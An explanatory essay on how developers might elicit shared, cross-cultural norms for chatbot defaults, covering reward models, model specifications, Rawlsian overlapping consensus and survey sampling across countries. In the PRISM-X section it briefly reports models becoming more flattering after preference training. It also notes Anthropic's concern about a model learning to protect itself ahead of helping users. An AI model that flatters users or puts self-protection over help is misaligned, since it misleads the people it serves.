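# Eliciting shared norms for AI behaviour across cultures

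## What it means to elicit shared norms for AI

Companies that build AI chatbots must decide how a chatbot behaves when its user has given no relevant instructions, such as whether it volunteers moral opinions, how it treats political disputes and what it refuses to write. Some have begun asking the public about these choices. Elicitation is any procedure that draws out people's norms, such as a survey, ranking task, vote, interview or discussion. Cross-cultural elicitation involves asking people in many countries and looking for standards that all of them can accept, because a developer usually trains one model and releases it worldwide.

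In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argued that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about what is good, so whoever picks the principles for an AI system risks imposing one set of beliefs on everyone else. He concluded that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles that people with different moralities can endorse, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it in.

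*CoVal*, a study by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published criteria for good answers that participants had rated or written themselves (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). One prompt was "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal" (polygyny is the marriage of one man to several women). For this prompt, one criterion with a positive score was to keep to the economics and leave out moral or religious comment unless the user asks for it. Others were to point out patriarchal power and the possible drawbacks for women, and to explain the Islamic background. ChatGPT has to respond to such a prompt, but it is hard to write one answer that satisfies all of these criteria.

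### How human judgements reach a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing. The developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Human judgements about good behaviour enter mainly at this second stage, through preference data and a written document.

Preference data come from raters, people who rank, score or comment on a model's answers. Take two possible answers to the Senegal prompt. Answer A explains that several wives mean more hands for farm work, and stops there. Answer B explains the same and adds what the arrangement can cost the wives. Each rater picks one. From a large number of such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a numerical score r. In the usual version the developer looks for scores that match this formula as closely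 as possible:

P(a rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If 60% of raters pick B, its score ends up about 0.4 points above A's, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to write answers with higher scores, which pushes it toward B for everyone who sends such a prompt, including people who think like the other 40%. Nobody has to write down a norm. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of how communities would set rules for chatbots, classes this as an inference-based approach, in which the model learns its values implicitly from the raters' choices.

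Developers usually tell raters what to look for. In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as their criteria because the words were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what they wanted. *Desired behaviors*, a review of the computer science literature, reports that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the list with small changes.

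The written document is called a model specification or constitution, and it states how a developer's model should behave. A developer can give these rules to human raters, who judge answers against them, or to a model that judges in their place. Engineers can also test the finished model against the text. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), describes its specification as a target to train toward and evaluate against, and admits that its released models do not yet fully match it. Employees write these documents. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final wording. Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, with contributions from colleagues and several Claude models.

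OpenAI and Anthropic write their documents differently, which affects how each might include a norm from the public. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority and adds worked examples. Anthropic used to train Claude on a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, but in January 2026 it moved to a long text meant to teach the model why it should act in certain ways (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise prefers judgement to rules, because it believes rules don't cover every situation. It is also concerned that training a model always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might teach it more generally to put protecting itself ahead of helping the user. For the Senegal prompt, a norm from the public might therefore become a line such as "add no moral comment unless asked" in OpenAI's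 document, and a consideration for the model to weigh in Anthropic's.

### Why one default reaches users everywhere

A default is what the model does when nobody has told it otherwise. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out five levels of authority for instructions. Root rules, mostly prohibitions on serious harm, bind everyone. System rules come from OpenAI and may vary with the product or the user's age. Next come instructions from developers (businesses that build on the model), then those from users. Guidelines come last, and a user can override them through context alone. For example, asking for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Some defaults sit at the user level instead, and only an explicit instruction overrides them.

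A person who types "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal" has not said whether they want moral comment. The model has to fall back on a default, which is the same whether the prompt comes from a student in Dakar or a journalist in Ohio. OpenAI says it writes such defaults down because a model could in theory work out the right behaviour from general principles each time, but the results would be less predictable. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the report on its public survey, acknowledges that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. It calls a model's defaults "powerful" and gives this as the reason for seeking the public's help with them.

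### Preference, value and norm

A preference is one person's liking for one answer over another. A rater's ranking does not show why she prefers an answer. If she puts answer A first, she may dislike long answers, think that outsiders should not lecture Senegalese villagers, or approve of polygyny.

Bergman and colleagues describe values as shared ideals about what is right or wrong. Respect for other people's customs and equality between women and men are both values. A norm for an AI model is a standard for what the model should or should not do in a kind of situation. One example is "When a user asks for the advantages of a contested custom, give them without moral comment unless the user wants it." This norm applies to prompts that no rater has seen, such as ones about arranged marriage or bullfighting, whereas a ranking of two answers about Senegal does not.

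Two raters can share a value and still want different norms. Both may care about equality for women, but one may want every answer on polygyny to name its harms, while the other wants them named only when the user's question is open enough to include them. People with different values can also want the same norm. A devout Muslim might want the model to withhold moral comment on polygyny out of respect for a lawful form of marriage, and a secular liberal might want this out of respect for the user's own judgement. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

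Papers use the terms "values" and "preferences" differently. *CALMA* (2025), a paper on fitting models to particular contexts, treats values as axes and preferences as positions along them. For the Senegal prompt, the amount of moral comment would be one axis, and raters would prefer different amounts. Somebody has to choose the axes before anyone can ask people where they stand.

Gabriel gives three reasons for caution about simply collecting people's preferences. They mainly concern preferences that an AI system would infer from behaviour, but they also apply to rankings. First, people sometimes prefer what harms them. Second, people have preferences about how others should live, as when a rater in Amsterdam favours an answer because it condemns other people's marriages. Third, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few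 opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than the fortunate do. A co-wife who has never had much choice might be content with an answer that leaves out what wives lose, and training data that included her ranking would then reflect her lack of choice.

Values are not a safe basis for AI norms either. Participants at the first SCAI, a conference on AI in Singapore, discussed how to elicit values and norms for AI systems. They started from the premise that users can have malicious intentions and people can have abhorrent values.

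### The stages of an elicitation

Projects differ a good deal in method, but a full elicitation goes through six steps.

1. Choose participants. The organisers decide which countries and groups to include, in what numbers, and what a person needs in order to take part. For its survey OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and required all of them to read English. Whether anyone from a polygynous household gets to judge the Senegal answers depends on this step.

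2. Write the questions and the options. Somebody picks the topics, the wording, the language and the candidate answers, meaning the responses among which a rater chooses. The Senegal prompt contains the word "advantages"; a prompt about the effects of polygyny on wives would have drawn other criteria. In OpenAI's study a language model produced the candidate answers, after first generating different points of view on what an ideal answer would be.

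3. Collect the answers. Hitzig and colleagues describe participants ranking four candidate answers per prompt and then rating six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Participants could add criteria of their own, which no one else rated. Bergman and colleagues had 44 people in the United States talk instead, in eight video focus groups, and score each chatbot reply for appropriateness before and after the conversation.

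4. Find agreement. This takes either an aggregation rule, which turns many people's answers into one result, or a discussion in which participants look for common ground. The rule may be an average, a majority, or a requirement that every group give its support. For the Senegal prompt OpenAI's researchers condensed the criteria to four that scored well and did not contradict each other. A neutral tone is on the short list, and so is a mention of how polygyny affects gender equality. The Islamic background is not.

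5. Write the rule. Judgements about one prompt have to become a standard for many, and the writer must decide how many: all questions about polygyny, all questions about marriage, or all questions about contested customs. The wording matters as much as the scope. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), a paper on combining public opinion with expert knowledge, makes the point that a vague principle such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" hands the real choice to whoever applies it. "Be culturally sensitive" would do the same here, since it leaves open whether naming patriarchal power is insensitive.

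6. Check the rule with the participants. The organisers show people the text, and ideally the behaviour it produces, and ask whether this is what they meant. OpenAI states that it did not take its final proposals back to the participants. Bergman and colleagues asked four outside experts to compare the rules with what the focus groups had said.

The steps can overlap or repeat. In the *STELA* project, each community's first focus group also named themes the researchers had missed, and the researchers included these in the examples for the next group.

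### What makes a culture dominant

The dominant culture in an elicitation is the one whose members write the questions, supply the options and the working language, or control the final text. The term describes a role. In OpenAI's survey, an American company filled that role, and the prompts were in English. If a Chinese developer drafted the prompts in Mandarin and edited the resulting rules, Chinese culture would be dominant for the users of that model, wherever they lived. This scenario is plausible, since Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) describes countries weighing whether to adopt American or Chinese systems.

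The dominant culture can also be a group within one country. Officials in Dakar who wrote a questionnaire in French for villagers who speak Wolof or Pulaar would be the dominant culture, even though everyone involved was Senegalese. A survey could recruit 90% of its participants in India, but a team in California would still hold the dominant role if it chose the prompts and worded the rule. Different cultures may also hold the role at different steps, for example when one drafts the questions and another makes the final decision on the text.

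### Different defaults for each country or each person

A developer could avoid part of the search for shared norms by giving up the single default. One way is localisation, which gives each country its own version. OpenAI is trying this with governments. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) reports a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods, and eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* covers talks about a version for the United Arab Emirates. The other way is personalisation, in which each user sets the model's tone and habits, or the model adapts to the information it has about the user. OpenAI also mentions a middle course as possible future work, which would offer several sets of defaults that reflect different value systems.

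Some shared defaults remain under any of these schemes. The model must answer new users before they have chosen any settings. A national version has to serve people who disagree with each other, such as the husband with three wives and the daughter who doesn't want a polygynous marriage for herself. Someone asking about polygyny in Senegal may well live in France, and it isn't obvious which country's default should apply. Someone also has to decide which settings users and governments may change, and that decision is itself a norm for everybody.

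OpenAI has drawn that line in its own products. Its prohibitions on helping with violence, persecution or mass surveillance hold for every deployment. OpenAI says localisation in ChatGPT may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". It also says that where local law forces the company to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in its answer what kind of information is missing and why. ChatGPT could therefore sound quite different in Senegal and the United States when it discusses polygyny. Mentioning the drawbacks for women seems more a matter of the balance of facts, and if so, one default would still cover both countries.

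## Overlapping consensus as the standard for a shared norm

Whoever writes a single default for users in both Senegal and the United States needs a way to tell whether people in both countries accept it. They can't wait for everyone to share a morality, and a majority vote could overrule a whole religion or region. Gabriel turned to the overlapping consensus, which Rawls devised for a single democratic state.

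### Rawls on agreement without a shared morality

*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) starts from the fact that people in a free society hold incompatible views about the meaning and purpose of life. Rawls expected this disagreement to last because he thought only oppressive state power could keep a whole society loyal to one comprehensive doctrine. He used that term for a religion or philosophy, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism, that informs much of a person's conduct.

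Rawls asked citizens to agree only on a conception of justice for their main political, social and economic institutions, one that takes no position on salvation or on how to live well. He compared its principles to theorems that people can reach from different premises. In his model case, three groups support the same constitution. One belongs to a religion whose account of faith leads to toleration. Another follows the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill. The third has no overall system of values, but finds that the political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

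Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it benefits from doing so. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other where neither could win, and either would have stopped if it had become dominant. In an overlapping consensus, each party would keep supporting the norm even if it gained the power to drop it. A government has only a modus vivendi with a foreign developer if it accepts even-handed answers about religion from the developer's chatbot but would end them as soon as it had a chatbot of its own.

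A survey answer doesn't show whether the respondent's agreement is a truce or a consensus, because her power stays the same while she answers. An organiser could ask whether she would still want the rule if her own country trained the model, though she might not know. Rawls thought that a truce could become a consensus over generations, since most people's doctrines are loose enough to accommodate the arrangement. They come to value it for the good it does, and if they later notice a conflict with their religion or philosophy, they may adjust their doctrine rather than reject the arrangement.

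### Agreement between societies

Rawls took his premises, such as the idea of citizens as free and equal, from the political culture of democracies. The world as a whole has no such common culture. In his essay *The Law of Peoples* (1993), Rawls looked for principles of international justice using a thought experiment, the original position, in which representatives choose principles without knowing the facts that would let them favour their own side. He ran the exercise first with representatives of liberal democracies, then with representatives of "decent hierarchical peoples", societies that are not liberal but respect basic human rights and consult their members on important decisions. Both groups arrived at principles that include a limited list of human rights and protect the sovereignty of peoples that honour it.

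The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor was less sure what the agreement would be about. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), he imagined civilisations that accept the same norms of conduct but justify them in incompatible ways, an idea he found in the earlier work of the French philosopher Jacques Maritain. But he warned that the language of rights has Western roots, and that other cultures may hold similar norms without expressing them as rights.

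Taylor contrasted "it is wrong to kill me" with "I have a right to life". Both forbid the killing, but the second also treats the protection as something I own, which I can in principle waive and help enforce. In Europe this legal form developed alongside a philosophy that gives great weight to the individual and to consent. Taylor proposed examining the two separately, because a society might adopt the legal form without the philosophy, or the reverse. He suspected that both would need to change before everyone could accept them. Finding a neutral name for the underlying value had also proved difficult. The political scientist Jack Donnelly offered "human dignity" as a universal value, but the Japanese scholar Yasuaki Onuma objected that dignity was itself a favourite term of Western philosophy. Taylor thought Onuma's alternative, spiritual and material well-being, might be too vague. In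 his view, people did not need a common name for the value as long as they agreed on the conduct.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked for even less agreement than Rawls, whose parties agree on principles. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes people in legal disputes who settle on an outcome and a modest reason for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. People can also agree on an abstraction but not on its particulars. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide for law students, quotes Sunstein's example that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" makes it possible to write a constitution, while agreement on particular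 practices makes it possible to live under one.

### One norm at three levels

Suppose a hospital gives its patients a chatbot. A woman with advanced cancer has a few weeks to live, and her sons have asked the staff not to tell her. She has just started taking tablets that relieve pain but do nothing to the tumour. She asks the chatbot whether the tablets will make her better.

Nearly everyone involved would probably agree that a medical chatbot should be honest, though for different reasons. A Catholic nurse may think lying is a sin, a doctor who has read Kant may think a lie takes a decision away from the patient, and the patient's sons may think families cannot trust a hospital that lies. This looks like an overlapping consensus, but the doctor and the sons may mean different things by honesty. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) observe in *Societal and technological progress as sewing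 an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* that some settings value blunt directness as honesty, while others put more weight on indirectness and saving face.

The difference shows when someone drafts the rule. The sons would reject "Tell patients their prognosis." They may accept "Never tell a patient anything false", because it permits silence, though the doctor may find it too weak. Taylor's point about rights also applies. A patient with a right to know her prognosis can waive it and die without hearing how many weeks she has left, but she has no such choice if the rule requires the chatbot to disclose the prognosis. Neither wording settles whether her sons can decline the information on her behalf.

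In this case, the chatbot could answer her in three ways. In answer A, it tells her that the tablets will not help and that she probably has a few weeks left. In answer B, it explains that the tablets treat the pain but not the cancer, and asks whether she wants to talk about the illness now or with someone beside her. In answer C, it promises that she will get stronger if she keeps taking the tablets. The doctor and the sons could well agree to accept B and reject C, the doctor because B lets her decide what to hear, and the sons because B spares her bad news she didn't ask for. This would be the kind of agreement Sunstein describes. But it would end if she replied that she wanted to know everything, because the doctor would want the chatbot to answer her and the sons would want it to send for the family.

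So a project can report agreement on honesty, or on answer B, and still have no rule for her next message.

### Gabriel's argument for AI

Gabriel began with the simplest way to apply Rawls, which is to align an AI system with the principles of justice its society already accepts. People use this approach when they criticise an algorithm by their own country's standards. In the United States, for instance, critics objected that software recommending who should get parole was not as fair as criminal justice requires.

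Gabriel gave three reasons why domestic principles are not enough. First, some societies widely support practices that oppress or harm people, and governing a territory does not in itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, even decent principles can clash, because well-meaning groups fight over what each regards as common sense. Third, advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide by country. Gabriel compared it with the internet, whose basic design still matters everywhere despite governments' efforts to localise it. This third reason has weakened a little since 2020, because OpenAI's Estonian pilot shows that a company can adapt a chatbot to one country. But OpenAI keeps its prohibitions the same everywhere, and those still need a justification that people in different countries can accept.

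Gabriel then looked for principles with global support and found human rights to be the leading candidate. Most people, whatever their society, accept that individuals deserve some protection from violence. Many also accept a claim to food, shelter, health care and education, and international law has codified these claims. People support these rights for different reasons, as Rawls's model requires. Some hold life sacred, others see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and others think rights have proved good at limiting harm. Gabriel cites scholars who find justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

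A developer who relied on human rights would still have a lot to work out. Negative rights, such as the right not to be tortured, have wide support but rule out only certain actions. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give an AI system more to aim for, but fewer people endorse them. Human rights doctrine also deals mainly with what states owe individuals, and is little help in deciding what a chatbot owes a woman who asks about her tablets.

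Another possible source of consensus was the ethical codes for AI that companies, governments and other bodies had already published. Jobin and colleagues (2019) analysed 84 of them and found a "global convergence" on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Gabriel asked whether these words meant the same thing in each code and whether the convergence was really global, and Jobin and colleagues' own findings gave him grounds for doubt on both counts. The codes differed on how to interpret the principles, why they mattered, whom they bound and how to implement them. The largest share of the codes came from private companies. Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented, which the researchers read as a sign of unequal power in the debate.

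An overlapping consensus allows for differences about why a principle matters, which Rawls expected and Gabriel welcomed, but differences about what the principle requires count against it. If "fairness" in one code means that an algorithm must be free of bias, and in another that the gains from AI must be shared, the two codes require different systems.

Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be "premature", and set out three conditions for one to emerge. The effort to find principles must be genuinely intercultural and inclusive, the principles must give concrete guidance across a range of situations, and they must be stable, so that people still endorse them after seeing them in practice. OpenAI's survey did not meet the first condition because it was open only to people who read English, and the company could not test the third because it never went back to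 the participants.

### Objections to the standard

People can agree on a word such as "fairness" and mean different things by it. Gabriel quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who argued that the published codes were too vague to guide action and that we should hesitate to celebrate agreement that conceals "deep political and normative disagreement". Rawls had seen this problem earlier, and held that citizens also need shared rules for weighing evidence and applying their principles. He called agreement on a conception of justice "worthless" without such rules.

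Sunstein's work suggests a partial defence of vagueness, since vague phrases let people who disagree write a constitution at all. But a state that adopts "freedom of speech" has courts, which spend decades deciding what the phrase covers, in public and with appeals. When a developer adopts "be honest with patients", the raters or the model that apply the phrase in training decide what it means, perhaps within weeks and out of public view. Vagueness is therefore more dangerous in a model specification than in a constitution. The remedy is to count a norm as shared only when people accept the written rule and agree on how it applies to a fair sample of cases, including awkward ones like the woman's next message.

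Other critics attack the starting point. Gabriel's version, like Rawls's, assumes that people are free and equal, which is a liberal idea. *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011), an essay on the blog *Understanding Society*, quotes Rawls's definition of the consensus, which includes all the "reasonable" opposing doctrines and excludes the rest. In 1987 Rawls had treated competing views of the good life as equally permissible if they respected the limits set by political justice. A developer who adopts the "reasonable" requirement can quite easily produce a consensus by classing objectors as unreasonable.

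*The Law of Peoples* doesn't fully escape the charge, because liberal peoples settle the principles among themselves before anyone else takes part. The philosopher Catherine Audard describes some critics who think Rawls tolerates non-liberal societies too readily and gives up too much on human rights, and others, cultural relativists such as John Gray, who think he applies a liberal scheme to the whole world when non-Western cultures may not accept it. An AI company that drafts its rules in California and then invites comment from abroad follows the same order.

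Defenders can point to Rawls, who admitted that a society might have to assert part of a contested doctrine, for instance against people who would fight a civil war over salvation. He asked how little it must assert, and in what form that would be least controversial. Taylor's separation of norms from philosophy also helps, since the sons in the hospital can accept "never tell a patient anything false" without believing that their mother is a free and equal citizen. It helps less with the survey procedure, because counting the daughter's answer the same as her grandfather's already assumes an equality that some families reject.

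Rawls also held that a people with a non-liberal idea of justice may reasonably ask for equal treatment among peoples, even if its own members lack full equality (quoted by Macedo in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*). An elicitation based on that idea would take one answer from each society and let the society decide who gives it, so it would probably record the grandfather's view and not the daughter's.

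So no version of the standard is neutral, but a developer can show how much the result depends on its assumptions by publishing which views it left out and also reporting the result with those views included.

The norms that meet this standard may be too thin to guide a model. Leibo and colleagues use the political theorist Michael Walzer's distinction between "thick" morality, a community's detailed ideas of virtue, duty or piety, and "thin" principles, such as preventing harm, that supposedly hold everywhere. They add that attempts to write thin principles for AI still bring in the designers' thick assumptions. A model that must offend nobody in any setting also ends up bland, which makes it little use to someone who needs comfort or precise advice.

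Rawls would accept much of the thinness. He thought political wisdom meant identifying the few questions that people can settle together, and the most urgent among them. A state can leave the rest to its citizens, but a chatbot has less room to do so. When a user asks how to bury his father, it must respond somehow, and refusing, asking a question back or surveying customs is also a choice about how to behave. A thin norm can still settle some cases. "Never tell a patient anything false" rules out answer C in every country, and people may find it easier to agree on prohibitions like this than on tone or how much information to volunteer.

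### Managing disagreement instead

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose to stop looking for a common morality. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would end up with the same values if they had enough time and information and were free of bias and coercion. Their main example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster. They cite research suggesting that some disagreements persist however much people learn or talk.

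Rawls also expected disagreement to persist, so this evidence does little to weaken the case for an overlapping consensus. Leibo and colleagues disagree with him mainly about what holds a divided society together. They credit courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, which people may respect because they think them legitimate, fear punishment or are simply used to them. Rawls would call much of that a modus vivendi and expect it to fail when power shifts. Leibo and colleagues reply, in effect, that societies have long run on such arrangements, and that pressing for one moral vision can itself become coercive.

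For AI they recommend many specialised systems instead of one meant to suit everybody. Each system would know more about its setting, communities would shape its norms, feedback would keep it up to date, and authority would be spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) adopt these four principles for AI that actively helps people flourish. They want users and communities to decide what flourishing means, as long as the system stays safe and cooperative.

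Much less would then depend on the single default. A hospital could tell its chatbot how local doctors break bad news. But this approach has the same limits as localisation. Leibo and colleagues want community norms to respect "broader societal constraints", and somebody still has to choose those constraints. The dying woman and her sons also belong to the same community.

### A floor before preferences

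In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose setting a non-negotiable floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness before asking anyone. Competence, meaning that the system solves the user's actual problem, is the goal, and the other three limit how the system may pursue it. Above the floor, they welcome variation both in conventions such as language and formality and in real trade-offs such as individualism against collectivism, but the floor overrides any popular value that conflicts with it.

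Their case rests on how many people hold values that AI companies publicly reject. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of World Values Survey respondents said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. Some of their other figures are weaker evidence. About nine in ten respondents in four Arab countries said people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but someone can say a practice is common and still resent it.

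Kazeev and Phan respond to the charge that the floor is itself a Western bundle by arguing that each part is judged against something other than popularity: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own estimate of what is true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They concede that the choice of these benchmarks is itself tradition-bound. Their reply is strongest for accuracy, since a vote can't change what the tablets do. But the floor may also exclude less than they hope. They present it as what keeps AI from endorsing practices such as domestic violence, yet by their own count more than 130 jurisdictions allow parents to hit their children. An accurate model would have to report the harm this does, but it's harder to see which of the four parts would stop it from leaving the decision to the parent.

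They clearly rule out answer C, which gives the dying woman false hope. False hope might get her to take her tablets, and a system trained only on outcomes would learn to offer it, so they make honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh. They let the model choose its framing, emphasis and timing, as an honest clinician can, but they count strategic omission for a user's own good as deception. Answer B tells her nothing false but leaves out that she is dying, and the developer would still have to decide whether that is a choice about timing or a strategic omission.

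## Choosing participants and comparing their answers across languages

Kazeev and Phan's floor leaves tone, formality and many real trade-offs open. A developer who wants the public to settle these has to decide whom to ask and work out whether a score of 7 from a rater in Dakar means the same as a 7 from a rater in Ohio.

### Ways of recruiting participants

The most demanding method is a probability sample, in which every adult in a country has a known chance of selection. It is slow and expensive because interviewers may have to reach villages without internet access. Many AI projects instead use crowdworkers, who have signed up with a company to do short paid tasks online.

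Organisers can set quotas to make such a panel look more like the population. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) capped men and women at 60% each in every region for *D3CODE*, a study of what people in 21 countries find offensive. They also aimed for at least 15% of participants aged 50 or over, but reached only 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 13% in Latin America. A quota controls only the traits it covers, so a sample with the right number of older women may still consist entirely of city dwellers with good English and fast broadband.

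Organisers can also correct a sample afterwards by weighting the answers. If people over 50 make up 30% of a country's adults but 15% of the sample, each of their answers counts double. Weighting can't make up for people who are missing from the panel altogether, such as a Senegalese co-wife who doesn't read English.

### Weighting by person or by country

A survey of several countries also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose three countries consider the norm "add no moral comment unless asked":

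| Country | Adults | Support |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 million | 40% |
| Y | 10 million | 70% |
| Z | 10 million | 70% |

If every person counts equally, 54 million of the 120 million adults support the norm, which is 45%. If every country counts equally, support is the average of 40%, 70% and 70%, which is 60%. A developer using majority rule would reject the norm in the first case and adopt it in the second.

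Weighting countries by population treats individuals as equals, but lets India and China outvote dozens of smaller countries. Weighting countries equally resembles Rawls's equality among peoples, but gives one Icelander more than 3,000 times the influence of one Indian. If a project pools its answers without choosing either rule, each country's weight depends on how many people the project recruited there, which favoured the United States in OpenAI's survey.

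The 40% in country X is the most useful figure for judging whether there is an overlapping consensus. It stays the same under either rule, and shows that most people in the largest country don't accept the norm. Organisers should therefore publish each country's result as well as the total.

### PRISM and its follow-up

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected opinions about chatbots from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a crowdworker platform. Prolific could match samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender only for the UK and the US, so the researchers recruited about 300 people from each. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies, with quotas meant to give each region a similar number of participants. All participants had to speak English, and the sample overall leaned white, Western and educated.

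Participants first completed a survey, in which they wrote a short set of instructions for an imaginary AI model. They then held up to six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about their values, and two about something that divides people in their community or country. Up to four models replied to each opening message. Participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with their favourite. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

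In the survey, participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect a user's values, with widely spread scores that averaged 54. The instructions participants wrote are closer to norms than their slider ratings are.

When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by these ratings, the order depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise, because random draws of 100 participants also changed the order of the top models.

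The researchers then simulated small groups choosing a model for everyone. They drew groups from the UK and US samples, let each group choose its highest-rated model, and checked how other people had rated that model. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to choose models that served people outside it less well. Compared with representative groups of 100 in the US, groups of 100 white participants chose models that did better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. No model was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on screen.

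For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the participants back in September 2025, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. The share of this group using chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32%. The researchers showed participants the instructions each had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited them. This is mildly encouraging evidence that shared principles could be stable, as Gabriel requires. But people may be reluctant to reject what they wrote earlier, and about two-thirds of the original participants did not take part.

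The researchers had also trained two models on the PRISM ratings, one on everyone's ratings pooled together and one that also learned each person's individual tastes. In blind comparisons of four models, participants picked the individual version in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version in 28.5%, and the same model without this training in 22.0%. On a 100-point scale, the individual version scored only about 1.5 points above the pooled one, which suggests that a single default trained on varied raters can please many of them. But the training also made both models wordier and more flattering, and participants tended to reward these traits. Their shared preferences therefore partly reflected a liking for flattery, which few people would state as a norm.

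### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save when it can't avoid killing someone. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reports 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories, but includes only 51,122 of them in its analysis after excluding repeat visitors and anyone who skipped any of the 13 dilemmas. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* gives a higher total of over three million by October 2017.

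Awad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, compared each country's average choices and sorted the countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Respondents' preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and several Muslim countries, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America.

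These respondents were volunteers who had heard about the site, had internet access and wanted to spend time on such dilemmas. With a million answers, the random error on a percentage is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the error from self-selection doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If the site attracted mainly students in one country and a broader public in another, the clusters would partly reflect that difference. Requiring a minimum number of respondents per country doesn't solve this problem. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, a study of 70,000 people run on the same website, included only countries with at least 200 complete responses, but its respondents were also volunteers.

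The table compares these samples with those from OpenAI's survey, *Community Alignment* and *Collective Constitutional AI*. Kirk and colleagues describe *Community Alignment* as another dataset designed to capture varied preferences. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic had members of the public vote on rules for a chatbot.

| Project | Size | Where | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | 75 countries | Crowdworkers who speak English; matched to the census in the UK and US only |
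| D3CODE | 4,309 people | 21 countries | Online panel of English readers; quotas for region, gender and age |
| Moral Machine | Over 1 million people | 233 countries and territories | Visitors to a website |
| OpenAI survey | About 1,000 people | 19 countries | English readers; about a third in the US |
| *Community Alignment* | 233,000 comparisons | 5 countries | Representative samples; several languages |
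| *Collective Constitutional AI* | About 1,000 people | US | Sample chosen to resemble US adults |

### When the same answer means different things

Even a perfect sample can mislead if people use the answer scale differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, take an example from Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest literacy and life expectancy of any Indian state, but also the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar has the lowest rate of self-reported illness, so it would seem healthier from these answers alone, even though people there die younger and have much worse medical care.

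Survey researchers describe the problem with a simple model. For a person in group g:

answer = intercept(g) + loading(g) × underlying view + error

The survey is meant to measure the underlying view. The intercept is the answer people in the group give when their view is neutral. The loading is how far their answer moves when their view moves by one point. The error covers slips and other accidents.

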